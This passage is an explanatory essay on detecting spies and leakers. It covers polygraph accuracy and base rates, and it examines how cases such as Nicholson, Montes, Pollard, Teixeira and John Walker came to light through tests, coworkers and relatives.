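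Almost all the research concerns tests about a specific incident, which are easier than screening. The committee measured accuracy from 57 such studies, most of which used mock crimes. It concluded that these tests separate liars from truthful people "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided that nobody has trained in countermeasures. The studies probably overstate accuracy. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, while in real cases the examiner often knows the other evidence, and a failed test can lead to the confession that researchers then count as proof that the test was right. The committee thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

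### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even an accurate test performs badly when very few of the people tested are guilty. The committee illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss would have an index of 0.50. The committee considered 0.90 better than agencies could expect from real screening.

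At a sensitive threshold, 8 of the 10 spies fail, along with 1,598 innocent people, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is about 0.5% (8 in 1,606). At a strict threshold, only 2 spies and 39 innocent people fail. The chance rises to about 5% (2 in 41), but the other 8 spies keep their access.

The same calculation works for any *base rate*, the share of spies among the people tested. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, the chance that a person who fails is a spy is:

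*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the committee's example, *s* is 80% and *f* is 16% at the sensitive threshold, against 20% and 0.39% at the strict one. Keeping those figures and changing only the base rate gives:

| Base rate | Chance that a person who fails is a spy: sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
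| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% |

The committee's base rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. It would mean about 4,000 spies among the 4.18 million people under continuous vetting, whereas PERSEREC's researchers found 209 in almost 70 years. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is at least as plausible, even though many spies are never caught and people who take polygraphs may be more likely targets for recruitment. At that rate, the sensitive test would flag about 2,000 innocent people for every spy.

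Polygraphs may also be less accurate than the example assumes. The National Research Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results against curves with index values of 0.81 and 0.91. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an index value of 0.81 would flag about 3,400 innocent people, instead of 1,600, to catch 8 of the 10 spies.

Passing is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. At the strict threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 among everyone tested. An agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9% of people, while the strict test classifies more than 99.5% correctly.

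Doctors sometimes accept a poor screening test because they can follow it with a better one, but the committee knew of no better test to follow the polygraph. It advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

The table also shows that a failed test is informative when other evidence has already narrowed the suspects. If one of ten suspects is a spy, a failure at the sensitive threshold raises the chance that the person who failed is the spy from 10% to 36%.

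### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, and Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator who spied for China, reportedly passed too. Robert Hanssen took no polygraph during his FBI career, so his case is evidence of a gap in coverage rather than a test error.

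These cases prove that a long-serving spy can pass a polygraph, but estimating how often this happens would also require a count of the spies who failed.

### How Harold Nicholson came under suspicion

Harold James Nicholson is the main counterexample. He joined the CIA in 1980 and became chief of station in Romania, then deputy chief in Kuala Lumpur, where his job included trying to recruit Russian intelligence officers. On 30 June 1994, the day after the last of four authorised meetings with one of them, $12,000 reached his savings account in Oregon. FBI agent Michael Lonergan described what followed in an affidavit he filed in the U.S. District Court in Alexandria.

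Nicholson spent the next two years teaching recruits at a CIA training centre in Virginia. He went abroad on leave twice a year, and each time unexplained money appeared in his accounts. On 31 December 1994, just back from Malaysia, he paid off debts at his credit union with 130 hundred-dollar bills.

In October 1995 he took two polygraph examinations as part of a routine security update. A computer analysis gave a 0.97 probability of deception on two questions about hidden dealings with a foreign intelligence service. During a third examination, on 4 December, he took deep breaths on the control questions until the examiner told him to stop. This time the analysis gave a probability of 0.88. Two weeks later he flew to Thailand, and over the following weeks he put another $26,900 of unexplained money into his accounts.

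The FBI opened its investigation in early 1996. Its agents matched his travel against his bank records and found the pattern of trips and deposits. Other evidence followed over the next few months:

- In March a Russian liaison officer asked the FBI for information about Chechen terrorism, explaining that his headquarters had sent the request worldwide. In April Nicholson asked CIA colleagues for material on Chechnya, supposedly for a training exercise, though his training centre had planned none on the subject.
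- In June a surveillance team followed him through Singapore. He doubled back and checked shop windows for followers, then got into a car with Russian embassy plates. The next morning he paid $8,300 in cash towards his credit card bill.
- In July a CIA computer audit showed him searching for "Russia" and "Chechnya" and trying to enter databases he had no authority to use.
- In August the FBI found a laptop in his van holding deleted files of secret material about Russia, along with his own long account of his polygraph examination.

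By then Nicholson was working at CIA headquarters. Bryan Denson, who wrote a book about the case, explains in The Irish Times' *The CIA officer who recruited his son to spy for Russia* that investigators had arranged the move to watch him. They hid a camera above his desk, and his deputy, John Maguire, secretly reported to the FBI. His new computer had no disk drive, so he photographed documents under the desk. Agents also intercepted a postcard in which he invited an "old friend" to go skiing in late November. They arrested him at Dulles airport on 16 November 1996 as he set off on a trip that was to end in Switzerland. He pleaded guilty, and in 1997 a judge sentenced him to more than 23 years in prison.

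Officials gave different accounts of the first lead on Nicholson. CIA director John Deutch credited the reforms made after Ames's arrest, including annual financial disclosure by all staff and a watch list for frequent travellers. Wise (1996), in *For Love or Money*, found no public evidence that either had drawn attention to Nicholson before the tests. At a news conference Deutch called the polygraph "one important thread", but when reporters asked whether the analysis of records had begun earlier, he said everything had happened at the same time. The FBI dated its suspicion to the October tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy*.

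Later accounts also mention an informant. According to Spyscape's *Blood Ties*, a Russian source told the FBI in 1995, before Nicholson failed his polygraph, that there was a mole in the CIA. The source gave a profile but no name. A 2015 Washington Times review of Denson's book also mentions a Russian source whose information cast suspicion on Nicholson. These accounts may share a single origin. Nothing in the court papers confirms them, though the FBI had reason to conceal an informant, as in Regan's case.

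If the tip was real, it provided the first lead and the polygraph helped identify Nicholson. This matters for judging the test because the chance that someone with a given score is guilty depends on how far the pool of suspects has already been narrowed. If the computer program treated deception and honesty as equally likely at the outset, a score of 0.97 would mean that charts like Nicholson's were about 32 times as common among liars as among truthful people. Such a score would raise the chance of guilt to only about 3% for an employee picked at random from a group with one spy in 1,000, but to about 63% for one of 20 people who fitted an informant's profile.

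Even without a tip, the test prompted an investigation that produced independent evidence, as the National Research Council later recommended polygraphs should do. By then, Nicholson had been spying for at least 15 months, and the deposits that helped prove the case had been in his bank records since June 1994.

### Admissions and deterrence

Defenders of the polygraph often base their argument on what people admit during the interview. The CIA's *SECOM Report on Polygraph*, by a security committee of the intelligence agencies, argues that examinations produce security information that agencies could not get otherwise, and cites foreign services' attempts to plant people who had already passed conventional checks. The report deliberately leaves aside the question of scientific reliability.

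These examples cannot establish a success rate. An agency would have to publish how many people it tested, how many admitted to espionage and how many would have said the same in an ordinary interview. O'Neill, who once oversaw vetting and hiring, describes applicants who make much smaller admissions. They volunteer minor security lapses, undeclared relationships or decades-old drug use when an examiner hints at an anomaly in the chart.

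The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably draw out admissions and deter some misconduct, but attributed both effects to people's belief that the machine works. By that reasoning, a convincing fake might work nearly as well. Managers who share the belief may also relax other precautions or trust a spy who has passed.

Examiners can become overconfident because their errors often go undiscovered. The Center for Inquiry (2005) recounts that one examiner told Minnesota legislators he had "never been shown to have made a mistake" in more than 20,000 tests. Agencies tend to use the test when other evidence is weak, so they often have little to check the result against. Examiners learn that they were right when someone confesses, but a spy who passes has no reason to reveal the mistake.

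### New technology and leak inquiries

The Pentagon is spending $31 million to update the polygraph, including scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). Earlier plans also covered AI analysis of voices and faces, but in the autumn of 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told reporters that its current research excluded both. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told Military Times that neither humans nor AI have reliable cues for detecting it. Better software may score charts more consistently, but it cannot distinguish fear from deceit if both produce the same chart.

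Officials have also used polygraphs on suspected leakers. In 2025 the FBI's director ordered examinations for more than two dozen people, including members of his own security detail, and the Department of Homeland Security tested widely. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan, Entous and Haberman, reported that investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff in the summer of 2026 over reports of munitions shortages. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* cited two sources who said nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

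That result does little to clear them. At the National Research Council's sensitive threshold, about 8 of 50 people would fail even if all were innocent. If nobody failed, the examiners probably used a threshold closer to the strict one, at which a leaker has a four in five chance of passing. Questions about a particular leak may work better than general screening, but the example already assumes a very good test.

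In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy and plans. According to an internal report cited by Caputo and Novelly (2026) in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says*, Sylvia acknowledged leaking classified information after failing four polygraphs. An official quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* said he had failed three, while two other Pentagon sources disputed that he had leaked classified information. By mid-November the military was preparing charges, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed*, but Sylvia had not been charged with any crime.

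If the reported admissions are accurate, they matter far more than the number of failed tests. Repeated failures are not independent evidence, because whatever made an innocent person react the first time may do so again. The National Research Council also found some evidence that truthful people can react as liars are expected to when others believe they are guilty. Prosecutors could not rely on the charts in a court-martial because a military rule excludes polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1998, noting the lack of consensus that such evidence was reliable.

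## Reports from coworkers

Coworkers share an office with an employee all week, while a polygraph examiner sees that person for a few hours every few years, so coworkers may notice an odd request or a full bag long before the next official check. Whether this exposes a spy depends on how they respond. Colleagues of Ana Montes, Jonathan Pollard and Jack Teixeira all noticed something wrong, but this led quickly to an arrest only in Pollard's case.

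### The 1996 report on Ana Montes

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) the following year and became one of its most respected Cuba analysts. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's heavily redacted *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how a coworker came to suspect her.

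On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two light aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, an exile group based in Miami. The next day Montes joined a crisis team at the Pentagon. The coworker heard second-hand that she had taken a phone call there, become visibly agitated and left at 8 p.m., two hours early. Montes later said she was exhausted and left between 8 and 10.

The coworker also found it suspicious that a meeting Montes had arranged took place on 23 February, the day before the attack. At the meeting, US officials debriefed representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had organised a tour of Cuba for retired American officers earlier that month. Around 25 February someone from the think tank told the press that the United States shared the blame for the attack. The coworker knew that Montes opposed American policy on Cuba. He concluded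 that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events to influence American opinion, and that she had helped. He reported his concerns to the DIA in April.

A DIA special agent interviewed Montes on 13 November, seven months later. She had recently filled in the forms for a routine reinvestigation and at first thought the interview was part of it. When she realised the agent was asking about the aircraft, she relaxed and gave satisfactory answers. Other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed what she said, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation. The reinvestigation found nothing of concern either. The DIA had finished reviewing it by March 1997, and she kept her clearance.

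The agent had checked a theory about one meeting. Montes could answer truthfully about that meeting whether or not she was a spy, so her answers were weak evidence of whether she was one. This is easy to see now, but in 1996 the agent had only a colleague's suspicions, some unwelcome political opinions and an early departure from work, none of which would have justified a wiretap.

According to a footnote in the review, another warning about Montes reached the DIA at some point from a DIA employee on loan to the FBI. The DIA agent who followed it up decided that the employee simply disliked her, and the warning led to no action. The published text omits the content of the warning, so it may have been only malice. But a colleague who dislikes someone can still be right about them, so personal hostility is a reason to look for other evidence before closing a file.

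### How the FBI's lead reached the old file

By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the American government. At first it judged that the person probably worked for the CIA. Investigators thought that travel to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay could be an important clue, but the Air Mobility Command routinely destroyed its travel records after six months, and the search for them produced no leads. Agents were working through a list of possibilities and had not yet reached the Defense Department, which was also on it.

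The FBI and the Defense Department were poorly placed to share information. The department had appointed its first liaison officer to the FBI's national security division only in March 1995, and he found the bureau uncomfortable with an outsider. When another Defense Department representative explained its personnel records to FBI agents, they were surprised to learn that the department had no central database.

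In 2000 investigators matched the FBI's information to the DIA's old file on Montes. The Inspector General describes this step under the heading "Serendipity", but most of the description is redacted in the published version. The match must have come by 27 November, when the DIA reported the investigation to the Pentagon office that monitored espionage inquiries.

The FBI then spent about ten months building a case. It wanted more time, hoping Montes would lead its agents to other Cuban spies. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, her managers were about to give her work related to the war in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director wanted the matter settled before the bombing started. The FBI arrested her on 21 September. She pleaded guilty in March 2002 and received a 25-year sentence that October.

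During the final interview, the agents told Montes that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given information implicating her. That may have been true, or they may have exaggerated what they knew to make her talk. Either way, the coworker's report was not the first lead in the investigation that ended in her conviction. It helped identify her by giving investigators a name to compare with the FBI's description of an unknown agent.

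The Inspector General blamed the delay in identifying Montes partly on rivalry between agencies and on managers who did not share what they knew. It is uncertain how much sooner better cooperation would have caught her, because the DIA may have held similar files on many innocent employees, and the coworker's suspicions became persuasive only alongside the FBI's lead. But if the agencies had combined their information in 1998, Montes could have lost her access two years earlier.

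### Jonathan Pollard's package

Pollard, a civilian analyst of terrorist threats for Navy intelligence, began passing documents to Israel in 1984. In the autumn of 1985 a colleague saw him leave the office with a package of classified material. Analysts sometimes had good reasons to carry documents to other agencies, so the package alone was weak evidence. His supervisor checked what material he had been requesting and found that much of it had nothing to do with his work.

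Investigators questioned Pollard on 18 November and arrested him three days later outside the Israeli embassy in Washington, which had turned him away. He pleaded guilty, and in 1987 a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

Pollard's supervisor had an advantage over the DIA agent who interviewed Montes because he knew what Pollard's job required and could compare it with a record of requests that Pollard could not explain away. Montes's job was to study Cuba, so a request for secret material about Cuba would have looked like diligence. By most accounts she also memorised documents instead of carrying them out of the building. A colleague watching for the signs that exposed Pollard would probably have missed her.

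Cases like Pollard's, where an office detects its own spy, may be in the minority. In *Treasonous Tides*, a history of more than 50 espionage cases that affected the US Navy and Marine Corps between 1898 and 2010, Ruder (2025) finds that shared counterintelligence information alerted the Navy to more than half of its spies. Coworkers' reports and all other sources account for the rest. However, another agency's tip could have begun with a suspicious colleague or relative, so Ruder's figure does not show how often coworkers provide the first lead. The figure is consistent with the claim in American training material that sources in foreign services account for about half of arrests.

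### Four warnings about Jack Teixeira

Teixeira's colleagues had much clearer evidence than Montes's coworker did. He was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and a leaker rather than a spy, because he shared secrets with a group on the social media site Discord. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) gives the FBI's assessment that he began posting classified text as early as February 2022. His colleagues first saw him reading intelligence that summer.

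| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor, but made no written record |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop his research, and wrote a memorandum |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and appeared to cite secret information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a second memorandum |
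| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again, despite the orders | Wrote a third memorandum, told squadron leaders and gave security officials a greatly toned-down account |

Nobody checked what the sticky note said or whether Teixeira shredded it. The security officials never saw the memoranda, so they did not know that he had already ignored two orders. They took no further action, and the FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year prison sentence.

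Even a prompt report would have come too late to prevent the first leaks. But Teixeira began posting photographs of documents only around January 2023, after the first three incidents. If his supervisors had reported him properly in September and security officials had cut off his access, he probably could not have posted the photographs. The Air Force Inspector General similarly concludes that proper reporting could have shortened the leaks by several months.

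The warnings may even have made matters worse. Teixeira reportedly said he started taking documents home because he feared being caught copying them at work. The inquiry does not connect this fear to his supervisors' orders, but being caught with the note could well have contributed to it. Confronting a suspect without telling security gives that person a chance to become more careful.

In a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023), the Air Force said it had found no evidence that his chain of command knew about the leaks. His supervisors had seen him reading material he did not need for his job, which could have been simple curiosity. Their duty was to report what they had seen to someone who could investigate, even if they could not tell whether it was curiosity or a crime.

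### Why his colleagues did not report him

The inquiry found that three people who understood their duty to report Teixeira deliberately failed to do so. The few members of the unit who knew most about his behaviour held back details because they feared that security officials might "overreact". Their prediction was reasonable, since the inquiry says that the officials would probably have restricted his access. A supervisor who thinks an airman is merely nosy may not want to risk the airman's career, but restricting Teixeira's access would have been the right response.

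Other people misunderstood the rules. Some thought that telling a supervisor was enough, though security incidents involving the most sensitive material had to go to a designated security official. Some believed that anyone with a clearance and a password was allowed to read anything on the network. The unit had encouraged this confusion by inviting computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which made it harder to report a specialist for reading intelligence.

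The disciplinary system also encouraged informal discipline. Teixeira was on federal duty, so his local superiors had to coordinate formal punishment with a squadron at a base in Maryland, which some witnesses said took extra time. According to the inquiry, supervisors in this position might prefer a spoken warning or an informal memorandum. These memoranda could accumulate without anyone outside the unit seeing the pattern.

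Inspectors also gathered the views of 199 full-time and part-time members of the wing in group sessions. Eighty percent thought their security training was ineffective and should move out of a yearly training day crowded with other compulsory subjects. They wanted group discussions, and many asked for practical exercises. Members also said they trusted colleagues without checking their access and let others follow them through secure doors.

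These results are suggestive, but they cannot show what generally stops people from reporting coworkers. The sessions took place after a notorious arrest, when blaming the training was easier than blaming oneself or a friend. What others in the room said may also have influenced people's answers. An opinion about training is also a poor measure of whether someone would report a colleague. A better study would present staff with realistic incidents, vary the seriousness of the consequences for the suspect, and ask staff in private what they would do.

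The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Such penalties may persuade other supervisors to report problems. They could also lead people to write less down, because the memoranda about Teixeira were evidence of how much his superiors knew.

### Which behaviour should arouse suspicion

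Many supposed warning signs are common in any workforce. Herbig found that disgruntlement was among the more common motives of Americans who began spying after 1990, behind money and divided loyalties. But most offices have disgruntled employees, and hardly any of them are spies. In a foreword to Ruder's book, Nayda Mannle, a former senior official in the Navy's investigative service, describes the usual culprit as a "cash-strapped, lonely young man", which could also describe thousands of innocent sailors.

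Odd hours have the same weakness. Suppose one of an agency's 10,000 employees is a spy and a tenth of the staff regularly work late. Even if the spy is one of them, about 1,000 innocent people also work late. If only one employee in 200 regularly requests material outside their duties, that sign applies to about 50 innocent people. Only about five innocent people would show both signs if the two habits were unrelated. But the habits probably go together, because keen analysts both stay late and read widely, so the real number would be higher.

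Requests outside a person's duties are more useful because a supervisor can check them. Brian Regan's searches for Iraqi and Libyan secrets were unrelated to his job, as was much of what Pollard requested. Teixeira needed access to the network to maintain it, but did not need to read the intelligence it carried. This check works only if managers have decided what each job requires, which is difficult for analysts and researchers with wide responsibilities.

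Coworkers also have good reason to ask questions when someone takes material out of the office, although legitimate couriers do this too. They can ask where a package is going and check with the recipient. Political opinions are much weaker evidence. Montes's coworker was right to distrust her, but plenty of loyal officials disagreed with American policy on Cuba, and treating dissent as a warning sign would produce many false accusations. It might also discourage honest analysts from saying what they think.

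Unexplained money can be a sign of spying, and a colleague of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames noticed his spending. But Herbig found that money was a motive for only 28% of those who began spying after 1990, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s. A programme that trains staff to look mainly for new cars and expensive watches will overlook people like Montes, who spied out of conviction.

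### How to make reports useful

Colleagues rarely see anything that proves spying, so employers need to hear about small incidents. People won't report those incidents if they expect every report to end in a suspension. Employers should therefore respond to a weak report by first checking the facts discreetly, such as by comparing someone's requests with their duties. Repeated violations after a direct order, as in Teixeira's case, justify restricting access while investigators find out more.

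A low threshold for reporting creates work, but the amount can be manageable. If one in 100 employees prompts a report each year, an organisation of 10,000 people will receive 100 reports. At two days each, they would take one investigator most of a year. Much larger volumes can do harm. Ruder argues that unproductive background investigations overwhelmed Navy counterintelligence during the early Cold War, and links this to its failure to catch John Walker's spy ring.

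The written record should separate what a colleague saw from what the colleague thinks it means. Montes's coworker had an elaborate theory about Cuban propaganda, and an investigator who found no support for the theory could easily dismiss the coworker too. Agencies also need to keep unproven reports long enough for them to be useful. The DIA's file on Montes was about four years old when investigators matched it to the FBI's lead, so a rule that deleted unsubstantiated allegations after two years would have destroyed it. Since many such files will concern innocent people, managers who decide on promotions should not be able to browse them.

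Someone must also be able to compare reports with other evidence. The Air Force already had an office that combined information from computer monitoring, personnel files, police and medical staff. An airman's report was supposed to reach it through the security offices of the wing and the higher command. In Teixeira's case, the full account never left his squadron, and the squadron did not know that his background check had found negative information. The security officials who received the toned-down report in January 2023 could have asked for the memoranda, but nobody had told them the memoranda existed.

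## Reports from spouses, relatives and friends

A spouse, relative or friend may know about the spying because the spy has confided in them or asked for help, while a coworker usually has to infer it from odd requests or a full bag. Those who know may still take a long time to report it. At least five people knew that John Walker was selling Navy secrets before any of them named him to the FBI: his wife Barbara, his daughter Laura, his brother, his son and a close friend.

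### Why Barbara Walker waited

Walker worked in a Navy communications centre in Norfolk, Virginia. In October 1967 he copied a key for decoding the next month's messages and sold the copy at the Soviet embassy in Washington, according to The Virginian-Pilot (2020). His wife soon found evidence of his spying. Ruder writes that she confronted him, he confessed, and she did nothing. She went with him on some of his spying trips, according to *Windflyer* (Andress and Batvinis, 2015).

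In 1974 Walker began recruiting his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, whose one concern was whether Barbara knew. Blum (1986) reports in *Spy Ring* that Walker testified he had assured Whitworth "that she would not be a problem". The Walkers divorced in 1976, the year he left the Navy. He kept selling what Whitworth supplied, and later recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor. He also tried to recruit Laura while she was an Army communications specialist, but she refused.

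Official checks gave Barbara little occasion to talk. *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (LaFraniere and Marcus, 1985) reports that, according to a Pentagon statement that year, neither Walker brother had ever undergone the clearance review due every five years. The Virginian-Pilot reports instead that Walker faked the forms when his review came up. If an investigator had interviewed Barbara, she might have lied, but she would not have had to contact the authorities herself.

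The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Wife Explains Delay on Spy Charges* (1985) reports that Barbara told a newspaper after the arrests that she had delayed reporting Walker to protect her family. A friend in Maine told LaFraniere and Marcus that in January 1984 Barbara asked for a tarot reading to help her decide whether to go to the FBI, because she could not tell whether Walker's talk of spying was true or just boasting. That is hard to reconcile with the trips she had made with him. She may have been unsure only whether he was still spying, or she may have been hiding how much she knew. She also had reason to fear prosecution for going on those trips, though prosecutors never charged her.

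Money was also a factor. Barbara was doing piecework in a shoe factory while her former husband owned a plane and a houseboat. On a visit to Norfolk in the summer of 1984, she demanded $10,000 from him, the same amount as the cash settlement in their divorce agreement. His business partner heard her threaten to "tell it all". Her former husband refused to pay and told her to think of the children.

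She did not know that one of those children was now a spy. According to Crime Library's *Family of Spies*, Michael warned his father about her threat, and Walker replied that she would never talk once she knew of Michael's part. They argued over who should tell her, and each thought the other had agreed to do it, so neither did. Barbara later said she could not have brought herself to report Walker if she had known.

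Barbara telephoned the FBI's Boston office on 17 November 1984, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). But in a television interview described in *Call to Religious Network Started Spy Case Rolling* (Spoler and Sinclair, 1985), her daughter Laura said that she had appealed to Barbara on 23 November, Barbara's 47th birthday, and that Barbara went to the FBI the next day. Blum also places the call in the week before the birthday, so Laura probably had the date wrong or gave herself too much credit.

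Laura had her own reason to want her father's spying exposed. She said her estranged husband had threatened to reveal it if she sought custody of their son, though her husband denied this. If she was right, two people had tried to use Walker's spying as leverage in a family dispute, and they would lose that leverage once someone reported it.

### How the FBI nearly lost the tip

The FBI waited two weeks to interview Barbara. She drank heavily during the interview, complained about alimony and had no proof, and the agent dismissed her story. About three months after the tip, the file reached the Norfolk office for a routine review before the FBI formally closed it. Joe Wolfinger, who led the squad there, and Robert Hunter, one of his agents, noticed that she had described a *dead drop*, in which a spy leaves a package at a hidden spot for someone else to collect. "How else could she know about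 such things?" Wolfinger asked when he recalled the case for The Virginian-Pilot.

Her account was detailed enough to justify checking, although she could have taken the details from spy fiction. Norfolk opened a case in February 1985.

Whitworth, another member of the ring, had already tried to report it. Between May and August 1984, he sent four anonymous letters to the FBI in San Francisco, offering to expose the spying in return for immunity, as his lawyer conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Admitted Spying in Letters to FBI, His Lawyer Says*. The FBI could reply only through a newspaper's personal ads, where it proposed a meeting in Mexico. Whitworth decided that the chance of discovery was "extremely remote" as long as he kept silent. Barbara called three months later. An agent who had read both his letters and her interview would have had good reason to take each more seriously.

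Crime Library gives the fullest account of the next few weeks, though it is a popular retelling. Barbara passed a polygraph. Laura confirmed Barbara's story and telephoned her father while the FBI listened, but he said nothing incriminating. Barbara then went to Norfolk, where she told her eldest daughter about the investigation and met Walker at a McDonald's. He asked whether she had gone to the FBI, and she said no. A relative who informs will probably keep seeing the suspect, and here one careless or angry remark could have ended the case.

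Agents began tapping Walker's telephones in early April and heard nothing useful for over a month. In mid-May he told relatives that he would miss a family funeral because of something only he could do that weekend. On Sunday 19 May agents followed his van to rural Maryland with three aircraft and about 20 cars, but lost him for three hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Intrigue of Walker Capture Related to Whitworth Jury* reports an FBI agent's testimony that, after they found him again at about 8 p.m., Walker left a grocery bag near a tree, with rubbish on top and documents from his son's aircraft carrier underneath. An agent mistakenly picked up the drink can that Walker had left as a signal for a Soviet diplomat, who then drove off without completing the exchange. Early the next morning agents telephoned Walker's motel room, told him someone had hit his van, and arrested him by the lift.

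The bag held 129 classified documents, and fingerprints on the package matched both John and Michael Walker. Michael and Arthur confessed. John pleaded guilty and testified against Whitworth in return for leniency towards his son. John and Arthur received life sentences, Whitworth 365 years and Michael 25 years.

When Barbara threatened to withhold her testimony unless prosecutors dropped the charges against Michael, officials replied that they had enough documents and other proof without her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Wife Held Not Crucial to Walker Spy Case*. She had provided both the first lead and Walker's name in a single telephone call, but a case that depended on her testimony might well have collapsed.

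Her call also came too late to prevent the worst of the damage. For about 15 years, Walker's ring had supplied material that helped the Soviet Union read Navy messages. Ruder judges that the Navy's communications were already secure again by the summer of 1983, when Whitworth stopped cooperating.

### Friends who reported sooner

Two of Ruder's other cases went much faster. In 1968 Edward Wine, a Navy sonar technician, kept index cards with classified notes on ship sounds in a crayon box at home. One drunken night he gave six of them to a drinking companion, Tom O'Neill, to sell to the Soviets in New York. O'Neill had second thoughts and went to the FBI, which had him keep meeting Wine for six weeks. Wine never reached a Soviet official, and a court-martial sentenced him to three years. In 1979 Lee Madsen, a Navy clerk at the Pentagon, asked an acquaintance to help him sell intelligence to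 drug smugglers, and the acquaintance also went to the FBI.

These men had far less to lose than Barbara Walker. They had not kept the secret for years, and no child of theirs would go to prison. They also learned of the plan before it was carried out, because both spies needed help finding a buyer. Friends with more to lose may be slower to report. Hassan Abujihaad, a former Navy signalman, had sent ship movements to the publishers of a jihadist website. According to Herbig, a roommate told investigators about Abujihaad's incriminating behaviour two years after seeing it. By then the roommate was himself under arrest over a planned attack on a shopping centre.

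Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, confided in a stranger who reported her. In May 2010 she told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, in online chats that she had sent a huge collection of classified documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. Lamo had assured her that he could treat the conversation as confidential, but he gave the chats to the authorities, later explaining that he feared the leaks would endanger lives. The Army detained her within about a week of the first message. A court-martial sentenced her in 2013 to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

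Officials already knew that someone was leaking, because WikiLeaks had published a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad. Lamo gave them a name and warned that far more was to come. His warning came too late to stop publication because WikiLeaks already had the files. Manning's need to talk may have done more to speed her arrest than anything her employer did. If she had told nobody, investigators would have had to work from the documents and computer records.

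Many relatives never report. Rosario Ames knew that her husband Aldrich was working for Moscow and helped him spend the money. Diana Toebbe kept watch while her husband left secrets about Navy submarines for what he believed was a foreign government. Reports also do not always lead to action. Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, reported suspicions about him about a decade before the arrest, but the FBI did not pursue them.

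### How often someone close to a spy knows

Herbig's tables do not show how many spies told a spouse or friend. The closest figures are for people whom a relative or friend recruited into spying.

| Began spying | Recruited people | By family | By a friend | Family and friends together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 33 | 2 | 5 | 21% |
| 1980–1989 | 27 | 3 | 9 | 44% |
| 1990–2015 | 27 | 3 | 8 | 41% |

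Together these are 30 people, or about one in seven of the 209 in her study. Someone close to each of them knew about the spying from the start. The true share of spies with a friend or relative who knew must be higher, because the table leaves out people like Barbara Walker, who knew but didn't recruit anyone. But the recruiters are the people least likely to call the FBI, since they would be reporting their own crime. The numbers are also small, and John Walker's brother and son probably account for two of the three family recruits of the 1980s.

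*Treason 101*, the training text that credits foreign sources with about half of arrests, lists tips from friends or spouses as another main route but gives no separate figure for them. It suggests that spies confide partly because they are lonely and partly because they have to explain strange trips and new money to the people they live with. It also notes that their relationships often break down, leaving someone who knows about the spying and resents the spy. Ruder counts the Walker case as only the second in the Navy's history, and the first in nearly 50 years, in which a report from a spy's partner led to a prosecution.

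### What a reporting channel for outsiders needs

An employer can require its staff to report suspicions, but a former wife has no such duty and may not know whom to call. A published telephone number would help if the person answering it knows what to ask. Barbara's drinking and anger were weak evidence of whether Walker was a spy, because a spy's former wife has at least as much reason to be bitter as any other former wife. The agent needed dates, places and methods that he could compare with Walker's travel and bank records.

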